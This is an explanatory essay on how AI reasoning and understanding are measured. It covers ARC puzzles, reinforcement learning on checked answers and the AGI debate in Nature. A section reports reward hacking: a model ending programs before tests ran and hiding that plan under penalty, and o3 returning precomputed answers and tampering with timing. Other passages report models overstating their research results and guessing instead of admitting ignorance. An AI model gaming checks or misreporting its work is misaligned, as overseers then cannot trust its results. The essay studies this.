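Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers measured its errors in using that concept as a "potemkin rate", on a scale where guessing scores 100%. The rate was 55% for recognising examples and 40% for both producing and editing them. On yes-or-no questions, a rate of 55% means that about 28% of answers were wrong.

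That is still far more than anyone would expect from a person who had just given the definition. DeepSeek-R1, the one model in the study trained to reason at length, did not clearly do better than the rest. Rhyme is perhaps an unfair example, since a text model has never heard words spoken, but that objection does not apply to game theory.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 another Apple team, including Mirzadeh, published "The Illusion of Thinking". It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

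On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely on hard puzzles, and as puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they could have written more. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had dropped to about zero by ten discs, and giving the models the solution method did not help.

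Alex Lawsen replied within days in "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", written with Anthropic's Claude. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move, and that the 32,767 moves required for 15 discs would not fit in the allowed output. When he asked for a program that prints the moves instead, several models wrote a correct one. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study had no solution.

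The last objection is decisive for those puzzles, but the others are weaker. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi needs only 1,023 moves, which would have fitted. Many textbooks contain programs that solve the puzzle, so a model that writes one may only be recalling it.

A better explanation is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 255 moves (eight discs) without a mistake 77% of the time, 1,023 moves 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves almost never. A steep fall in whole-puzzle accuracy can therefore come from a small, constant error rate per move, much as exact-match scoring made abilities seem to emerge suddenly.

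Two later studies tested parts of this. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments. When they used only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages. In November Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant asked a small OpenAI model for one move at a time, with the strategy in the prompt, and took votes among repeated answers. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without any errors.

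So the model could apply the rule at any single step but could not reliably do so a thousand times in a row. People can't either without pen and paper, but they tend to notice their mistakes, whereas Meyerson's team had to build the checking into the software around the model.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can buy skill with training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without the weights in his full formula, the idea for a system that reaches a given level of skill is roughly

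intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system starts with, experience is what it has encountered, and generalisation difficulty is how far the new cases go beyond both. By this measure, a child who plays a card game decently after three hands is more intelligent than a program that plays equally well after three million.

To test it, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Here is a simple made-up puzzle in the same format, with digits for colours.

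| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, top row | 0 0 3 | 5 0 0 | 0 7 7 |
| Input, middle row | 0 0 3 | 5 5 0 | 0 0 7 |
| Input, bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 |
| Output, top row | 3 0 0 | 0 0 5 | ? |
| Output, middle row | 3 0 0 | 0 5 5 | ? |
| Output, bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | ? |

Example 1 fits at least two rules: mirroring the grid from left to right, or sliding the shape two places to the left. Of these, only mirroring also fits Example 2, so the answer is 7 7 0, then 7 0 0, then 2 0 0. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a network has no large set of examples to learn it from.

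### Scores on the ARC puzzles

The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Pretraining alone hardly helped, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. Scores in that year's competition reached 53.5%, partly because entrants trained their networks further on each puzzle's examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

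ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 for the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

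Some of that rise probably came from training on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files use those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation concluded that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. It also describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The test puzzles would stay secret, but most would then be similar to something in the training data. In Chollet's formula, this counts as more experience, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

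For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation therefore made the hidden tests different from the public examples. The puzzles are now small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed it.

Scores depend on the number of moves. If a good human player needs h moves for a level and the model needs a moves, the model's score for that level is about (h/a)², so taking twice as many moves earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth only one-fifteenth of the total. A model that completed only the first level of such games, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%.

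At the launch, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September.

The September figure depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness keeps only the model's written notes from turn to turn. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

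| Model | Standard harness, % | Reasoning kept between turns, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |

The figures come from ARC Prize, including its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI had already found in July that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests, but Sol completed all six levels with those settings. The models had failed largely because the test limited their memory between turns. People remember what happened from one move to the next, so the second column seems the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should also manage with the standard harness.

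GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded the rules of each game in a shorthand it made up while playing. But testing it on the 55 hidden games cost almost $19,000, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid people around $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

Specially built systems have also caught up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs offline on a compressed open model. For ARC-AGI-2, separate agents write programs to transform the grids and test them on the examples. For ARC-AGI-3, they keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.2% for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% for ARC-AGI-3. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%. Faisal reports that a model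 of only 76 million parameters, smaller than GPT-1 and trained from scratch, reached 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2, so broad pretraining isn't necessary for moderate success.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote with two colleagues earlier in 2026 that high scores do not amount to general intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* describes how pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could also do so with new photographs, though nobody thinks they have the human concept of a person. It also cites a study in which models and people gave similar ratings to news sources, but the models stayed confident when there was little evidence.

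The paper's general point still holds, but its claim that models are unreliable when they face something new without human help has not held up well. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test how models handle such situations. A developer could still have trained on similar games, and the games have fixed rules and a definite end. For these reasons, ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, even though it considers the result a large step. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

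### How these failures differ from shortcuts

An image network that used grass to recognise cows and a language model that subtracted the small kiwis had both learnt a pattern that usually works in their training data. Researchers exposed both by finding cases where that pattern and the right rule give different answers.

The language models' failures tend to be less complete. On the hard cases in HANS, the text classifiers scored far below chance because they almost always applied the wrong rule. GPT-4 scored only 13% on unlikely coded messages, but it must have done some real decoding to get any right, because a whole string of unlikely words can't be guessed. Its decoding was too unreliable to overcome its bias towards ordinary sentences.

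A language model's failures are also easier to repair than a classifier's. Developers could not tell the pneumonia network to ignore the metal token on the X-ray, so they had to change the training data and retrain it. Adding one sentence fixed the transparent-bag failure, and giving Astra a way to keep its reasoning fixed its failure. However, a classifier's shortcut affects one task, while a language model's bias towards likely text can affect any task, including ones nobody has thought to test.

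A model that fails an altered test may still understand something, just as people who understand addition still make mistakes in long sums. But if a small, irrelevant change causes the failure, the original was a poor test, because something irrelevant was helping the model pass. GPT-3.5's mistake about the transparent bag is better evidence that its earlier passes were unreliable than that it cannot represent beliefs at all.

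Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing a claim about understanding until it fits the evidence, by describing either the system or what it understands more exactly. For example, "GPT-4 understands what people believe" is too broad, but it could be narrowed to "GPT-4 can usually work out what a character believes when the story makes clear what the character has seen". Claims about ARC-AGI-3 need a more exact description of the system, because GPT-6 Astra played nearly perfectly when its reasoning was kept between turns but scored 62.7% when it wasn't.

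## Training on checked answers, from 2024

OpenAI's o3, which did far better than GPT-4o on the first ARC puzzles, reasoned at length before answering. Developers teach models to do this largely by setting them problems whose answers a program can check and reinforcing the solutions that pass. The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to a 2024 paper by Nathan Lambert and colleagues. The reward comes from a fixed test, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker, whereas InstructGPT's came from a network that predicted people's rankings.

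### One problem, four attempts

Suppose the problem is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The training program has the answer, 47, but no worked solution. It samples several solutions from the model and compares each final answer with 47.

| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
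|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 + 20 | 53 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 33 + 20 − 6 | 47 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 34 + 19 − 6 | 47 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 33 + 20 − 7 | 46 | 0 | −1 |

The last column shows how each attempt did compared with the others. In the most common algorithm, GRPO, the program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, as *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains:

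A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Leaving out some safeguards that keep each step small, the loss is

L = −Σ A_i log p(y_i | x)

where x is the problem and y_i is the model's i-th solution. If every A_i were 1 and the solutions came from the web, this would be the ordinary next-token loss. So attempts 2 and 3 serve as training text that the model wrote for itself, while the same step runs in reverse for attempts 1 and 4 and makes their tokens less likely. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all four had failed, there would have been nothing to reinforce.

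Training on checked answers resembles the labelled task of 2012 in some ways. Somebody has to collect problems with known answers, and an answer such as "47" serves as the label, as "dog" did for a photograph. A pass or fail carries even less information than an ImageNet label, at most one bit, and the model may have to write thousands of tokens to get it.

But the label specifies only the final answer. The model writes everything before that, and many different solutions can pass the check. Some checks don't need a known answer. A proof checker, for example, will accept a valid proof of something nobody has proved before. The method also depends on pretraining, because a network with random weights would write gibberish, fail every attempt and never improve.

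In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, on checked answers straight after pretraining. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that such gains came mostly from making a model reliable at what it could already do. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

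pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better than the originals with one attempt, but the originals overtook them in mathematics when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Results were similar in coding and in problems with pictures. On one mathematics and science test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

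Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* how both can happen at once. Here is a made-up test with two problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average score, one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average score, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Someone who asks only once is far better off with the trained model, even though it no longer solves problem B. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect little progress on the hardest problems. The program can reinforce only solutions the model happens to write, so a problem the model never solves provides no training signal. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did widen the range of problems it could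 solve.

One reply is that many of the original models' successes in later attempts were lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had another language model check the reasoning as well as the answer. When they counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

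Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the original model's solutions to AIME problems that it rarely got right, and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Luck also cannot explain their coding results, because a guess will almost never pass a set of unit tests. But Wen and colleagues tested other coding models and found that training did extend the range of problems those models could solve. The outcome seems to depend on the model and how it was trained.

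Experiments on small, artificial problems show more clearly what reinforcement learning changes. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used two kinds of arithmetic problem. In one, the model had a starting number and a list of operations to apply. In the other, it had the result and needed to find the starting number. They first taught one version of a small Qwen model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the models with one method levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy. No new method appeared, and the model with both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it had learnt which method suited which problem.

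Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies. Their transformer simplified strings of symbols by fixed rules, so they could check every step. With reinforcement learning, it learned to combine several steps into one valid move, and it then solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. When they instead trained the model on its own successful solutions, it improved less and took many invalid shortcuts. The main result also held for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model simplifying logic circuits.

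Wang and colleagues show that a model can go from almost never solving a problem to solving it fairly often without learning any new step. They trained models only on single operations in made-up systems of algebra and tested them on chains of two to five. The success rate on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps. Raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% would therefore take a five-step problem from one success in about 400 attempts to one in six. Whether this improvement is a new ability or an old one made reliable depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

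Real problems also require a solver to choose which skills to combine. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and they solved almost none of the problems that needed a new strategy. Training on combinations seems to work better. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that could already apply certain functions to strings of letters, and rewarded it for applying them one after another. It learnt to handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also recommends training on whole multi-step tasks, which improved the separate skills too.

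The training can select, sharpen and combine skills a model already has, and combining them can produce procedures that the original model would almost never have found. None of these experiments shows training creating a skill from nothing. They also used small models and short training runs, so the limit that Yue and colleagues measured in 2025 may not apply to the largest models of late 2026.

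### Passing the check without doing the task

The third attempt in the example earned full marks because its two wrong counts cancelled out. A model can also learn to pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, when asked for a program that sorts lists, it might write one that recognises the lists in the unit tests and prints the expected results.

The sorting program takes a shortcut by relying on the test cases, much as the star-and-moon network relied on position to match its labels. A classifier's training pictures determine how often a shortcut and the intended rule disagree, but here the model writes the attempts, so the share that pass the check without doing the task can grow during training. If one attempt in 10,000 passes this way, training reinforces it, and the next batch will probably contain more like it.

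In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learnt, while training on coding tasks, to end the program before all the tests had run. Its written reasoning often mentioned the plan. When they penalised such reasoning, the model tended to stop mentioning the plan but kept cheating. The same year, the evaluation group METR asked o3 to write a fast program. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

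A proof checker is much harder to fool, but it can still have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has seen no agent try this without being told to. Lean's developers responded with more independent checkers. Breitner built one whose own correctness has a formal proof, and within weeks people used it on the most famous problem in mathematics.

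### Results beyond the training text

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

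The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after four checks, which they described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the steps. One of these programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

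Alpöge contributed substantially. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes working on a simplified version of the problem that combined two quite different ideas. He then steered the work to the corresponding setting for the actual problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One of Claude's suggestions was how many times to repeat a standard construction called a theta lift, and Alpöge expected this choice to astonish other mathematicians.

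Claude could not have recalled the whole proof, because nobody had published one. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a long draft with colleagues, but Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach and far from ready. Claude could still have learnt many of the parts from existing papers, and the argument derives from a known method of Stepanov's. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to judge yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that version too.

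Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many operations it takes to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³, and decades of human work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's report that month explains that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means a billion operations instead of the school method's trillion. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers re-proved it. The new paper showed that no method can do better. People mainly contributed the earlier theory and some of the checking. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that favoured the most likely answer, as GPT-4 did with ciphers, would have got it wrong.

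The third result is from physics. In October, Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a test of 50 unpublished calculations, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Physicists had chosen the questions and defined them precisely, so the test does not measure whether a model can decide which calculations are worth doing. The physicists had also worked out the answers, and disagreements with the model revealed errors in some of their solutions. With only 50 questions, the true success rate could be nearer 90%, but because the calculations were unpublished, the result is strong evidence that the model can do more than recall answers.

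### Where checks are slow or missing

Epoch AI, a research group, set a less well-defined task in October. Two models had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models came closer but already had information about the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of their ability to invent one.

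This task did have a check, since Epoch AI could measure the gain. But every idea needed an expensive experiment, and a small improvement can be noise, whereas a proof checker can establish whether each step is valid with little computation. A model can learn from a million checked attempts at algebra far more easily than from a million training runs. The usefulness of a check for training therefore depends on its speed, cost and precision, as well as on whether the task has a right answer.

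For other tasks, hardly any check exists. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. A developer can have people or another model grade the podcast, but then the training rewards whatever impresses the grader.

Even when a question has a plain factual answer, a badly chosen reward can encourage a model to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point instead, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing scores better only when p is above one half. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that tests and training that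 don't penalise wrong answers encourage models to make things up.

Some of the strongest models still often guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 had done so on 50% in October, and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. The gap between these models suggests that developers can train a model to admit ignorance. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed this often despite a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, with its reasoning kept, so that score is a poor guide to how far to trust it on an obscure date.

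### The exchange in Nature

People already disagreed about whether these strengths and weaknesses add up to general intelligence. In a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that they do. They defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that this requires breadth across many fields and competence in each. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of thinking, because people with general intelligence lack some of these too.

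They sorted the evidence into three levels. At the lowest level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. The expert level includes olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels and that people credit each other with intelligence on weaker evidence.

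They answer several objections with comparisons. In passages quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers, they argue that a model's need for vast training text does not count against it, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who took one. They also argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. In the discussion there, Daniel Story objected that this is hard to reconcile with their definition. He argued that if the standard is what people can do, and some of those tasks involve moving around in the world, then requiring them isn't a bias.

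Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature that the comment had lowered the standard. They argued that the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, especially unfamiliar ones. They pointed out that models still depended on people to set tasks and correct mistakes, and had trouble with long chains of reasoning. By then, language models had solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The three dismissed the solutions as quick recombinations of known techniques, citing Terence Tao, and added that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

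That last argument does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had tried to prove. The charge of recombination is also weaker here. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that people prize the problem because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes such a connection, though mathematicians are still working through the proof. A valid argument of 17 million lines is also hard to reconcile with a general weakness at long reasoning.

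The claim that models depend on people has held up better. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the early work, physicists defined all 50 calculations, and the models that Epoch AI left to find their own ideas did poorly. Those models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is consistent with the complaint that models need people to evaluate their work.

The new proofs strengthen Chen and colleagues' case for depth and arguably reach their superhuman level in mathematics, at least for a model working with a mathematician, but they add much less to the case for breadth. Epoch AI's result doesn't refute their argument, since they require only that models match individual people, and very few people could invent a training method either. The guessing rates are a bigger problem for them. They answered worries about made-up facts by noting that people have false memories and that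 the problem was shrinking. But a competent professor can usually tell you which questions fall outside her field, while two of the leading models of late 2026 often guess instead of saying they don't know.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a separate letter to Nature, objected to judging people and models alike by their behaviour. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict tokens, and he thinks that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to intelligence. He would change his mind only if a model behaved in ways that its known mechanism could not explain.

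No result, including the later ones, could meet that test, because everything a computer does follows from its program and its inputs. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also explains less than the letter implies. That description fits both a network that memorises sums and one that adds by placing numbers on a circle. It also fits GPT-2, which could not have proved anything about the zeta function.
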